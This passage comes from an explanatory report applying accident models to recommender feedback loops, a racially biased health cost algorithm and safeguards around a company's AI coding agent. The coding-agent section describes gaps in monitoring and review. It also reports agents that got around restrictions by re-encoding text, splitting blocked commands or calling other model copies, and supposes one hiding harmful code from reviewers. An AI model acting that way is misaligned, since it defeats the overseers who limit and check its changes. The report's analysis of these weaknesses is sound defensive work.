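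Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For some of them, the researchers moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed. Such posts made up 36 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

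Users also engaged with the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate, which suggests that they partly made up for the reduction through their own choices. A recommender would normally learn from those choices.

Reducing reshared posts made no difference to attitudes either, according to the summary of an interview with Guess in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. But participants in these experiments had usually been using the ordinary feed for some time. If it had already influenced them, a few months of a different feed might not undo the effect.

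### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, supports that suspicion. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of these feeds for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

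People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more. Their policy priorities and their views on the war in Ukraine and on criminal investigations into Donald Trump became more conservative, by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, even though about three times as many people took part in that comparison.

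The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those moved to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. Users keep following these accounts after they switch the algorithm off, so the posts keep appearing and part of the algorithm's influence remains.

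This explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to a new one. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the effects are small by the usual standards but appeared after only seven weeks.

Conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, compared with 5.4 per cent in their chronological ones, so the algorithmic feed is not simply a loop that gives people more of what they already like. The extra conservative posts may reflect what other users engaged with or the company's decisions, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

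### Moving hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested only one link in the loop, the effect of posts on feelings. The researchers recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without X's cooperation. Science published a later version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

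A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as hostile. After three days with the normal feed, the extension spent seven days moving hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and adding more for others. Moving them down reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent, and adding more increased it by 23 per cent, each compared with a control group.

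Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 degrees, and seeing more lowered it by 2.48. The researchers equate each effect with roughly three years of change in American public feeling. But both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. Anger and sadness also changed while participants used the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

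These findings conflict less with the earlier Facebook and Instagram research than Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggested. Nyhan and colleagues moved all posts from like-minded sources, including nonpolitical ones, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted the most hostile posts. The effects may also be compatible in size. If ratings have a standard deviation of more than about 21 degrees, the Facebook experiment could not have ruled out a change of 2.5 degrees, although the two studies did not measure hostility in exactly the same way.

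### Is engagement the wrong goal?

Any harm from this loop looks like a component interaction accident under the working test. The recommender selects items as its designers intended, the company retrains it as planned, and users have no specification to violate. A perfect copy of the recommender would not prevent the harm, and in Jiang and colleagues' model a more accurate one makes things worse. The classification is less certain for real platforms because outsiders do not know everything the companies specified.

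Critics reply that the goal itself is defective. A recommender designed to maximize engagement, meaning clicks, likes, shares and time spent, can succeed while making its users angrier or worse informed. Chaney and colleagues judged recommenders by how much users benefited, but they observe that companies usually optimize them for clicks or revenue.

Any accident can be blamed on a flawed specification, but the argument is stronger for recommender systems than it was for the Mars lander. A sentence was left out of the lander's specification by mistake, whereas a social media company chooses its recommender's goal and can change it while the system is running. If the company also promises users a feed that is good for them, the recommender may meet its own specification while violating a more important one, as the lander's software did.

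The experiments partly support the critics. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues found that people engaged more with political posts than with other posts, so a recommender optimized for engagement probably shows more political posts, some of which will be hostile.

Other findings suggest that changing the goal would not be enough. The 2024 version of Piccardi and colleagues' study found that hostile posts received no more engagement than other political posts, and that moving them had no significant effect on likes, shares or time spent. The chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram were not designed to maximize engagement, yet they contained more untrustworthy content and left attitudes unchanged. The recommenders in Chaney and colleagues' simulation were designed to estimate what users would enjoy,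 but they still made users more alike because their training data came from earlier recommendations.

An investigator who considers the goal defective will ask who chose it, what alternatives the company tested and what its staff knew about the effects. The investigator will probably recommend a different goal or a limit on certain content, and hold the company responsible. The finding that hostile posts can be moved with little loss strengthens the case against the company, since it would have had an easy remedy.

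An investigator who blames the interaction needs other evidence, most importantly a record of what the system showed each user, including items the user ignored. The remedies would be to show some items at random, keep adding new ones, and correct the training data for the influence of earlier recommendations. Chaney and colleagues tried such a correction in a preliminary test, and it made users better off and less alike.

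An investigator could also test the two explanations by comparing new accounts with old ones. A bad goal should affect a new account almost immediately, while a harmful loop should do more damage the longer someone uses the system. The YouTube experiment counts against a strong loop on that platform, because viewing did not become more extreme as the runs went on. The lasting change in the accounts people followed on X is evidence for one there.

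### A harm without a date

All three kinds of accident model have difficulty with a gradual change in millions of people's opinions because it has no distinct moment at which it happens. Flash events, by contrast, last minutes, and even the price of the fly book peaked on a particular day.

An investigator using a linear model could start the chain at the launch of the algorithmic feed, the company's decision to aim for engagement, or a user's first click, and little in the evidence favours one over the others. The model is more useful for a single user of X, because the chain clearly starts on the day that person switches to the algorithmic feed. It also supports giving new users a chronological feed as a sensible precaution. But switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effects, so removing that first cause would not cure existing users.

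An investigator using the Swiss cheese model would look for weak defences, such as poor moderation, settings that few people use and a lack of outside audits. They might also notice a flaw in how companies test recommenders, which Reason would call a latent condition. Companies often check whether a new system can predict past choices, but as Chaney and colleagues explain, the old system influenced those choices, so the test favours new systems that resemble it. However, there is no moment here when the holes line up and no identifiable victim, so the comparison with disease that gave epidemiological models their name is more helpful. The experiments on X resemble research on a mild pollutant, in which a small average difference between exposed and unexposed groups is the only visible sign of harm.

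A STAMP analysis does not need one specific event to investigate if the investigator writes the safety constraint as a limit on something measurable. For example, the constraint might be that the variety of topics in a user's feed must not fall by more than half in a month unless the user asks for it. The harm can then be dated to the day the feed crosses the limit, although someone has to choose and justify that limit. The analysis would also identify a gap in the recommender's process model, which contains users' responses to what they saw and treats cycling videos that nobody was shown almost the same as videos that nobody wanted. Showing users occasional random items would supply some of the missing feedback, and surveys could show how people feel after using the feed.

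In this case, a systemic model makes a feedback loop too easy to believe in. The same diagram of recommendations, clicks and retraining describes YouTube, where following the recommendations led to more moderate viewing, and X, where the algorithm moved opinions in one direction. As with the booksellers' multipliers, the outcome depends on whether each round enlarges or reduces the previous change. Measuring this requires long records of what each user saw and chose. Companies hold those records, so outside researchers have had to rely on automated accounts and browser extensions.

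## A care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

A widely used American health algorithm learned from medical bills that already reflected unequal access to care, much as a recommender system learns from choices that its own earlier selections influenced. Hospitals used the algorithm's scores to decide which patients should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

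The researchers did not name the product. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group sells through its subsidiary Optum.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The extra help was a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospital in the study used the algorithm to rank its patients. The algorithm automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. Doctors of patients who scored above the 55th percentile received background information and a prompt to consider the programme.

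Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy at the same score, so the gap did not come only from how doctors recorded diagnoses.

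To estimate how many places were affected, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly swapped a healthier White patient above the threshold for a sicker Black patient below it, until the two were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real replacement algorithm would probably raise the share less, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses that year, which no algorithm could have known in advance.

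The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the spending on Black patients went to specialists and hospital surgery, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulties with transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

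Two hypothetical patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $9,000 a year. The other misses appointments because they cannot get time off work, and their care costs $7,200. An algorithm that accurately predicts cost would rank the first patient higher, even though the second needs at least as much help.

### Did the algorithm fail?

UnitedHealth replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". If predicting cost was the specification, the working test classifies this as a component interaction accident, because a perfect copy of the model would have predicted costs and led to the same patients being passed over. The harm came from using a sound cost predictor to select patients for a programme meant for the sick, in a health system that spent less on Black patients.

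Obermeyer and colleagues, however, say the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. The algorithm failed by that standard, and meeting it would have prevented much of the harm. The Mars lander's software raised the same difficulty. UnitedHealth also made its statement after the criticism, so the statement is weaker evidence than a specification written beforehand.

### Predicting something else

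A program's label is the quantity it learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic illnesses. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of active chronic illnesses |
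|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Total cost was a questionable label even for a hospital that only wanted to save money. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the algorithm trained on avoidable cost was better than the one trained on total cost at finding the patients who would have emergencies. The algorithm trained on illness was nearly as good at this as the total-cost algorithm, and it selected almost twice the proportion of Black patients.

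The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

### A survey of 100 AI incidents

Walsh and Schulker, two data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, later used the case to try out CAST, the investigation procedure based on STAMP. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025) begins with a survey of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. They used categories developed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to select incidents in which AI had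 caused, or nearly caused, tangible harm to a specific person or organisation.

The 100 incidents involved only seven kinds of loss and fourteen kinds of hazard. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage, mostly from AI systems that move, such as vehicles. The usual hazard was that the system did not keep a safe distance from something. Losses of freedom, income or benefits came mainly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. The hazards there were wrongly punishing people or withholding benefits. Walsh and Schulker conclude that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions behind them may be.

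The database gives analysts a useful starting list of losses, but it doesn't show how common each kind is, because it depends on what people notice and report. The selection also favours harms with an identifiable victim, so a petrol price that is slightly too high, or a small shift in millions of people's opinions, would probably not qualify.

Even the care-management case fits awkwardly into a list of incidents. The AI Incident Database dates it (*Incident 124*) to 24 October 2019, when news of the research came out, although the patients' records were four to six years old by then. An automatic classification in the entry gives the main cause as "AI", and CAST is meant to produce a better explanation.

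### The CAST analysis, step by step

In the first of CAST's five steps, the analyst assembles basic information. Walsh and Schulker define the loss as death or injury, and the hazard as the system not enrolling high-risk patients. The matching safety constraint is that the system must enrol them. Walsh and Schulker then list the events, from the creation of a programme with limited places, through the choice of cost as a stand-in for need, to the discovery of the disparity.

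The constraint needs more work. A programme with too few places will always leave out some high-risk patients, so the hospital would violate the constraint even if it treated both groups equally. "High-risk" could also mean likely to be expensive, in which case the algorithm worked as intended. A more useful constraint would require that equally ill patients have an equal chance of a place. The loss is also inferred, because Obermeyer and colleagues measured how sick patients were at a given score, not what happened to those who didn't get a place.

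The second step is to draw the control structure. Hospital administrators approve or reject the algorithm, and engineers train it on past claims. The algorithm enrols patients or refers them to doctors, who can also enrol them. Clinical data and claims flow back from the patients.

In the third step, the analyst examines what each controller did and why it seemed reasonable at the time. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare advise investigators to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. Walsh and Schulker's findings were:

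| Controller | Responsibility | Part in the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved an algorithm that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | Could not see how it worked, and had no feedback on its results in use |
| Engineers | Build an algorithm that does this | Chose the stand-in | Knew little about the medical and social context, had no better measure of need, and had no feedback on results |
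| Algorithm | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | Predicted future claims instead of future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | The algorithm assigned patients automatically, and doctors trusted it and had a similar bias |

The fourth step looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, and Walsh and Schulker find three. The algorithm had too much authority, nobody received feedback on its decisions once it was in use, and the people involved did not share what they knew. Administrators and doctors did not understand how the algorithm produced scores, and the engineers did not know what the doctors knew about patients' lives.

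The last step is a programme of improvements, with four recommendations:

- Include medical experts and people from varied backgrounds in designing and reviewing the algorithm.
- Choose a different label, such as the number of active chronic illnesses.
- Collect and publish anonymised results of the algorithm's decisions.
- Try other ways of dividing the work between people and the algorithm, for example by having it audit doctors' choices.

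### How good are the reasons?

Walsh and Schulker cite no interviews or internal documents from the hospital or the manufacturer, so the reasons they give are hypotheses, and some fit the evidence poorly. The engineers probably did have a better measure of need, since the manufacturer could count chronic illnesses in its own data as soon as the researchers contacted it.

Obermeyer and colleagues offer a more convincing reason for the engineers' choice. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. The programme was also partly intended to save money. According to the Star Tribune, hospitals had started using such algorithms to cope with new insurance contracts that made them bear some of the financial risk of their patients' care. The engineers therefore had good commercial reasons to predict cost, whatever they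 knew about unequal access to care.

The doctors' role is harder to judge. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3 per cent of the chronic illnesses among the hospital's patients, compared with 3.4 per cent under random selection. Doctors who shared the algorithm's bias could have produced this result, but so could doctors who had little influence over enrolment. Enrolment also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home.

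The algorithm also had less control over enrolment than Walsh and Schulker suggest. They write that the hospital automatically enrolled everyone above the 97th percentile, but Obermeyer and colleagues say only that the hospital identified these patients for enrolment. About 3 per cent of patients were above that threshold, but only 1.3 per cent of the sample was enrolled. Most of the patients the algorithm identified were therefore not enrolled, and a fuller investigation would have examined the reasons.

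A fuller investigation would also map a larger control structure. A worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare examines a Comair jet that took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The aircraft had no faults. The analyst began with the crew and added another controller whenever the existing ones did not account for what had happened, eventually including the airline, the airport, the chart supplier and the federal regulator. Walsh and Schulker's diagram seems to place the engineers within the hospital's own system, and it omits Optum, the insurers and the regulators.

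### Would a new label have been enough?

An investigator using a linear accident model could name the use of cost as the label as the root cause and look no further. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* comes close to this reading when it identifies the mismatch between cost and need as the decisive problem. Changing the label is a specific, cheap and partly tested remedy, and it is the second of Walsh and Schulker's four recommendations. MIT OpenCourseWare warns that looking for a root cause gives investigators an illusion of control, but in this case the label accounts for most of the measured disparity. The linear model is probably sufficient for repairing this one algorithm.

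On an epidemiological reading, the weakness is spread over several layers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests gaps in the knowledge of data scientists, ethics and compliance teams, and clinicians. The natural remedy is training, which might have helped because the hospital could have achieved a lot without changing the original algorithm. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from those with similar scores, 26.9 per cent of those enrolled would have been Black. Choosing purely by predicted health would have raised this only to 29.2 per cent. But a doctor would need the new health prediction to make these choices, so knowing about the bias would not be enough.

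CAST adds most by examining feedback. The 84 per cent reduction was calculated from existing data, and it measures illness among patients with equal scores, not who received care or whether their health improved. A health label that counts diagnoses will also understate the needs of people with poor access to care if their illnesses are undiagnosed. A hospital would not discover this unless it checked the results after changing the label.

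However, the feedback has to measure the right thing. A hospital that compared predicted with actual costs for each racial group would have concluded that the original algorithm was fair. Walsh and Schulker suggest tracking the number of chronic illnesses among enrolled patients, which would help if the hospital broke the figures down by race and included unenrolled patients with similar scores. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether health algorithms in use lead to biased results.

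A CAST analysis also covers the people who approved the proxy. Walsh and Schulker go no further than the hospital's administrators, but the Society of Actuaries' comparison suggests that the whole industry had accepted cost as the standard of accuracy. By industry estimates, health organisations apply algorithms of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. Changing the label that Impact Pro predicts would not help patients whose hospitals use a competing product, and buyers who compare products by their accuracy on cost might prefer the competitor. The accuracy standard needed to change across the industry, but the letter that New York's insurance and health regulators sent on 25 October 2019 dealt with one company. In it, they told UnitedHealth to show that its algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

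## Ordinary variation in an AI coding pipeline

Walsh and Schulker began with a known harm and worked back to the decisions behind it. Erik Hollnagel's method, FRAM, traces how ordinary variations combine into an unwanted outcome. An analyst using it starts instead by describing how people and machines normally get a job done when it goes well, including the small adjustments they make when time or information is short.

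In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used FRAM to examine a coding agent, a language-model program that writes and runs code, inside the company that developed it. They wanted to find out whether safeguards that all work as designed could still weaken through everyday use, not to investigate an accident.

### Success and failure from the same source

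*The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) bases the method on four principles. First, things go right and go wrong in much the same way. Second, people adjust their work because instructions never cover every situation, and the adjustments are only approximate because time and information are limited. Third, the resulting variation in one activity is rarely large enough to cause an accident, but variations in several activities can combine into an outcome out of proportion to any of them. Fourth, variations can strengthen one another, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance.

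The principle that success and failure have the same source does not always hold. At Knight Capital, the server that failed was running different code from the other seven. An investigator who expected success and failure to have the same source might have been slow to compare the servers. The principle is more useful when a harmful code change has passed through the same checks as thousands of harmless ones.

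Hollnagel also maintains that FRAM has no built-in accident model. That is hard to accept, since the four principles already lead an analyst to look for ordinary variation instead of broken parts. He is right in the narrower sense that a FRAM analyst does not assume any particular structure, while a STAMP analyst arranges controllers in a hierarchy from the start.

### Functions and their six aspects

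A function is an activity that produces a result, and the analyst names it with a verb, as in "to review code". People, organisations and machines can carry out functions. Each function has up to six aspects. Most of the examples below come from a software team that Tomohiro Oda and colleagues describe in *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (Macedo and Pierce, 2022), but the examples for the resource and time aspects are invented.

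| Aspect | What it covers | Example for "to review code" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what the function works on | Finished source code |
| Output | The result | A review report |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand, though it does not start the function | A request for a review |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | Two hours of a reviewer's time |
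| Control | What guides or supervises the function | Advice from the quality control team |
| Time | Deadlines, durations and the order of work | Before Friday's release |

When an analyst gives one function's output the same name as an aspect of another function, software links the two. This link is called a coupling. For example, the coders' source code is the input to the review, and the review report is the input to quality control. Every input, resource or other requirement of a function under study must be the output of some other function, so if one has no source, part of the work is missing from the model.

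Oda and colleagues then add a program that checks the code's style. The quality control team reads the program's reports and requests a human review only if the code looks suspicious, so coders no longer have to wait for a review every time. The new couplings also create a risk that Oda and colleagues do not discuss. Neatly written code with a dangerous flaw might get no human review, even if the program works as intended and the quality control team and reviewers do their jobs.

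A model could grow without end, because every resource and rule has a source that could be added to it. The analyst therefore separates foreground functions, whose variation might affect the outcome, from background functions, which the analyst treats as constant during the activity. Even a wrong written instruction can belong to the background, because it stays the same while someone follows it. If the analysis covers a period long enough for the instruction to change, writing and updating it becomes a foreground function.

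After identifying the functions, the analyst describes how the output of each foreground function might vary. The analyst then takes a particular situation and follows the variation along the couplings active in it. Finally, the analyst proposes ways to monitor the variation, reduce the harmful part and encourage any that helps. Hollnagel (2017) adds a preliminary step of stating the model's purpose.

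### How variation spreads

In the simplest version of the method, an output can vary in timing and precision. It can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. A precise output meets the recipient's needs. An acceptable one requires the recipient to adjust somewhat, and an imprecise one has to be checked or interpreted first, which takes time meant for something else.

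A function can vary because of something internal, such as a tired reviewer, or something in its surroundings, such as a deadline. It can also vary because of another function it is coupled to. If a developer gives a coding agent a vague instruction, the agent has to guess what the developer wants, and the reviewer then has to work out whether the guess was right. The variation can also shrink along the way, for instance if the reviewer notices that the instruction is vague and asks the developer about it.

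Hollnagel takes the word "resonance" from physics, where it describes how a child on a swing goes higher if each push matches the swing's own rhythm. He uses it only as an analogy. In FRAM, resonance means that ordinary variations coincide and reinforce one another until the effect is noticeable. The variations do not have to repeat at regular intervals, and the analyst does not calculate a frequency, as an engineer could for the swing.

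Each step that analysts trace is an ordinary cause. The developer's vague instruction, for example, causes extra work for the reviewer. This is difficult to reconcile with the claim in *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, on the method's website, that resonance is more than a simple combination of causal links. The more defensible claim is that no single link explains the outcome.

FRAM also gives little idea of how likely an outcome is. Hollnagel's handbook attributes this mostly to the lack of an accepted way to quantify variation. Slater (2025), in *What is a Function in FRAM?*, claims that the method now allows quantitative prediction. But *Beyond Resource Expansion*, a study of how hospitals cope with surges in demand, still calls quantifying the six aspects "quite challenging". A function with many couplings is therefore a good place to start looking for problems, but the diagram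 alone cannot show that a problem exists.

### A coding agent and its safeguards

Carlucci and colleagues modelled an imaginary AI company, using documents published by real ones, current laws and research on controlling AI. They focused on "loss of control", which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop AI's changes to a company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed that the company had sensible safeguards, including limits on what the AI agent can access, human review of its code and automated monitoring.

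Their FRAM model has four foreground functions and two background functions:

| Function | Who carries it out | How the output varies |
|---|---|---|
| To develop software using the agent | Developer | Instructions range from detailed to vague, and approvals from careful to automatic |
| To generate and run code changes | Coding agent | Code may be sound or subtly wrong, and the agent's explanation accurate or misleading |
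| To integrate changes into the shared code | Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | Human review ranges from thorough to cursory |
| To monitor the agent | Monitoring programs and human analysts | Warnings may be correct, false, missing or late |
| To provide computing infrastructure | Platform engineers | Treated as stable |
| To set policies and permissions | Safety and security staff and managers | Treated as stable during a single coding task |

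Companies have documented some of this variation. Anthropic, for example, has acknowledged that its developers often approve some code changes and simple commands automatically.

The decision to integrate a change is coupled to several other parts of the pipeline. The reviewer receives the developer's request and the agent's code and explanation. The company's review rules also affect the decision, and the monitoring programs may supply a risk score. But Anthropic and OpenAI both say their monitoring happens after the agent's session, so the score may arrive when the change is already in the shared code. According to the documents that Carlucci and colleagues cite, OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9 per cent of the company's internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people review about 30 summaries a week.

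### Four ways for the safeguards to weaken

Carlucci and colleagues derived four "resonance patterns" from the model. In the one they call correlated control drift, several safeguards loosen together over weeks or months. Managers grant more and more exceptions to the permission rules. Staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all result from the same pressures: the wish to work faster, tiredness with false alarms, and growing trust in the agent.

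This pattern is plausible, but the diagram does little to explain it. Carlucci and colleagues treat policy-setting as a foreground function for this pattern, which the method allows, but their published table lists only its outputs. The model therefore omits the pressures that make the policies drift. A fuller version would include inputs to policy-setting, such as complaints about false alarms.

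The same researchers found a related gap when they used a different method to study companies' published safety frameworks. The public record describes who or what enforces rules such as access limits, but not who keeps the rules up to date. The companies may have assigned this job without disclosing it.

A model upgrade can suddenly create a similar gap. Suppose staff have tuned the monitoring programs to the mistakes of last year's model, and the company then gives its developers a new model that makes fewer mistakes but different ones. The monitoring programs work as before, but they check for the wrong mistakes. Of the four patterns, this one is the least like resonance because it starts with a clear event on a specific date. An investigator using a linear accident model would probably find it quickly. The remedy is to recalibrate the safeguards before anyone uses the new model.

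The remaining patterns concern the standards people use to judge the agent's work. A coding agent reads the existing code before it writes more. As its own code, tests and documentation accumulate, they become the standard for judging later changes. Suppose an agent wrongly treats a missing expiry date as "never expires" and writes a test that expects this. Months later, a developer writes the rule correctly and the test fails, so the correct code appears to be wrong.

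This is a feedback loop like the one in a recommender system. The standard gets worse only if the agent adds faulty tests faster than developers correct them. A company could check this by having people who haven't seen the agent's tests write some of their own from the original requirements, then comparing the results.

Reviewers may also rely too much on the agent's explanation of its code. They read it before or alongside the code, so they tend to check that the code does what the explanation describes instead of asking what else the code might do. Carlucci and colleagues point out that this could affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time, so extra review hours would not solve the problem. Asking reviewers to read the code first might solve it, but this would slow each review, and a good explanation does help people understand a complicated change.

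### A year of growth with the same reviewers

Together, these small shifts can have a large effect. Suppose a company's coding agent produces 200 code changes a month, and its reviewers have 100 hours a month to check them, or 30 minutes for each change. If the number of changes grows by 10 per cent a month while the review hours stay the same, after a year the reviewers will receive about 628 changes a month (200 × 1.1¹²) and have less than 10 minutes for each.

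Suppose also that 2 per cent of the changes contain a serious flaw. At first the reviewers miss a fifth of these flaws, and the monitoring misses two-fifths. A year later the hurried reviewers miss half, and the monitoring misses three-fifths because the company has relaxed its alert thresholds to reduce false alarms.

| | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 200 | 628 |
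| Review time for each change | 30 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| Serious flaws a month | 4 | 12.6 |
| Share missed by reviewers | 20% | 50% |
| Share missed by monitoring | 40% | 60% |
| Flaws missed by both a month | 0.3 | 3.8 |

Uncaught flaws rise from about one every three months to nearly four a month, roughly a twelvefold increase, although no single quantity in the example more than about triples. The total increase is much larger than any individual change because the effects of the changes multiply. The calculation does not involve frequency.

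The result assumes that the reviewers and the monitoring miss flaws independently of each other. If they tend to overlook the same ones, as many as half of the flaws could get through, or about six a month. Carlucci and colleagues consider this possible because some of the monitors and reviewers are themselves language models. On the other hand, ten minutes might be plenty if the changes have also become smaller and simpler.

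To keep spending 30 minutes reviewing each change, the company would need about 314 review hours a month by the end of the year. It could also limit how many changes the agent submits. A simple alarm for when the average review time fell below 15 minutes would alert managers after eight months, but it would help only if someone had the authority to respond.

### What investigators would recommend

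Suppose one of the missed flaws deletes customers' records. An investigator using a linear model would trace the loss to a line of code and to the reviewer who approved it after nine minutes. The company has to fix the line in any case, but retraining the reviewer would achieve less because the next reviewer will also have about nine minutes.

An investigator using the Swiss cheese model would examine the tests, the review and the monitoring, and would probably find the shortage of reviewers and the relaxed thresholds. These are latent conditions in Reason's sense, so the model explains much of this accident. But adding a second reviewer for every change could backfire, like the second physicist in the overloaded radiotherapy clinic. If both reviews have to fit into the same 100 hours, each reviewer has less than five minutes per change.

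A FRAM analyst would also study the changes that caused no trouble. They would find that reviewers approved most changes within ten minutes, usually without harm, so a quick approval cannot by itself explain the loss. The analyst would recommend matching review hours to the volume of changes and tracking whether they stay matched. An investigator using STAMP might recommend something similar after asking who was responsible for adjusting the review hours.

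Carlucci and colleagues suggest that a company track how much of the agent's work it monitors, how long people take to intervene after an alert, and how many changes there are per reviewer. The company could also re-examine a sample of completed reviews and record the number and age of exceptions to the permission rules. They also suggest that regulators consider requiring these figures at regular intervals, because a published safety framework can describe a safeguard but cannot show whether it still works. An auditor would receive the full data, and the public would see only summaries because some details could help attackers.

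It is less clear whether the deletion of the records would count as a component interaction accident. The reviewers and the monitoring could both have met their specifications, but the agent wrote faulty code. If its specification required correct code, the agent failed, and replacing it with a perfect copy would have prevented the loss. Companies that review all of an agent's code, however, evidently do not expect the code to be faultless. If the specification requires only code that is usually good enough to submit for review, the agent may have met it, in which case the loss came from how the parts worked together.

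### Imagined work and deliberate evasion

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their sources mostly describe "work-as-imagined", the work as designers and managers picture it, whereas Hollnagel designed FRAM for "work-as-done", what people actually do. The four patterns follow from how the functions depend on one another, but nobody has confirmed that they occur in practice. The researchers also do not rank the patterns, because they have no data on how often each might happen or how much harm it would do.

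They used a language model to help find couplings and suggest possible patterns, so the four patterns are candidates, not a complete list. They discarded two early ideas. One, in which the agent leaked data through side effects of its work, seemed unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other, about decaying control software, turned out to describe ordinary software maintenance. Other analysts might have chosen different functions from the same documents.

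Another difficulty was that FRAM usually assumes machines vary little. A coding agent's output varies as much as a person's and depends as heavily on context, but the agent works much faster. Carlucci and colleagues had to override the assumption, and they suggest that the method may need a formal extension. The problem may be smaller than this implies, because Hollnagel's handbook treats machines as stable only if there is no reason to believe otherwise. But the handbook lacks guidance on how something that is neither a conventional machine nor a person tends to vary.

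The most serious limit of FRAM is that it doesn't account for an agent that deliberately evades its safeguards. The method assumes that everyone is trying to do the work reasonably well under imperfect conditions. If an agent learned which changes reviewers skim and hid harmful code in them, its behaviour would not be ordinary variation. The sources that Carlucci and colleagues used describe agents that got around restrictions by disguising text in another encoding, splitting up a blocked command or calling other copies of the same model. The four patterns could still be real, because none of them requires an intention to evade safeguards, but a company also needs to test its safeguards against an agent that is trying to defeat them.

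### Studies that observe the work

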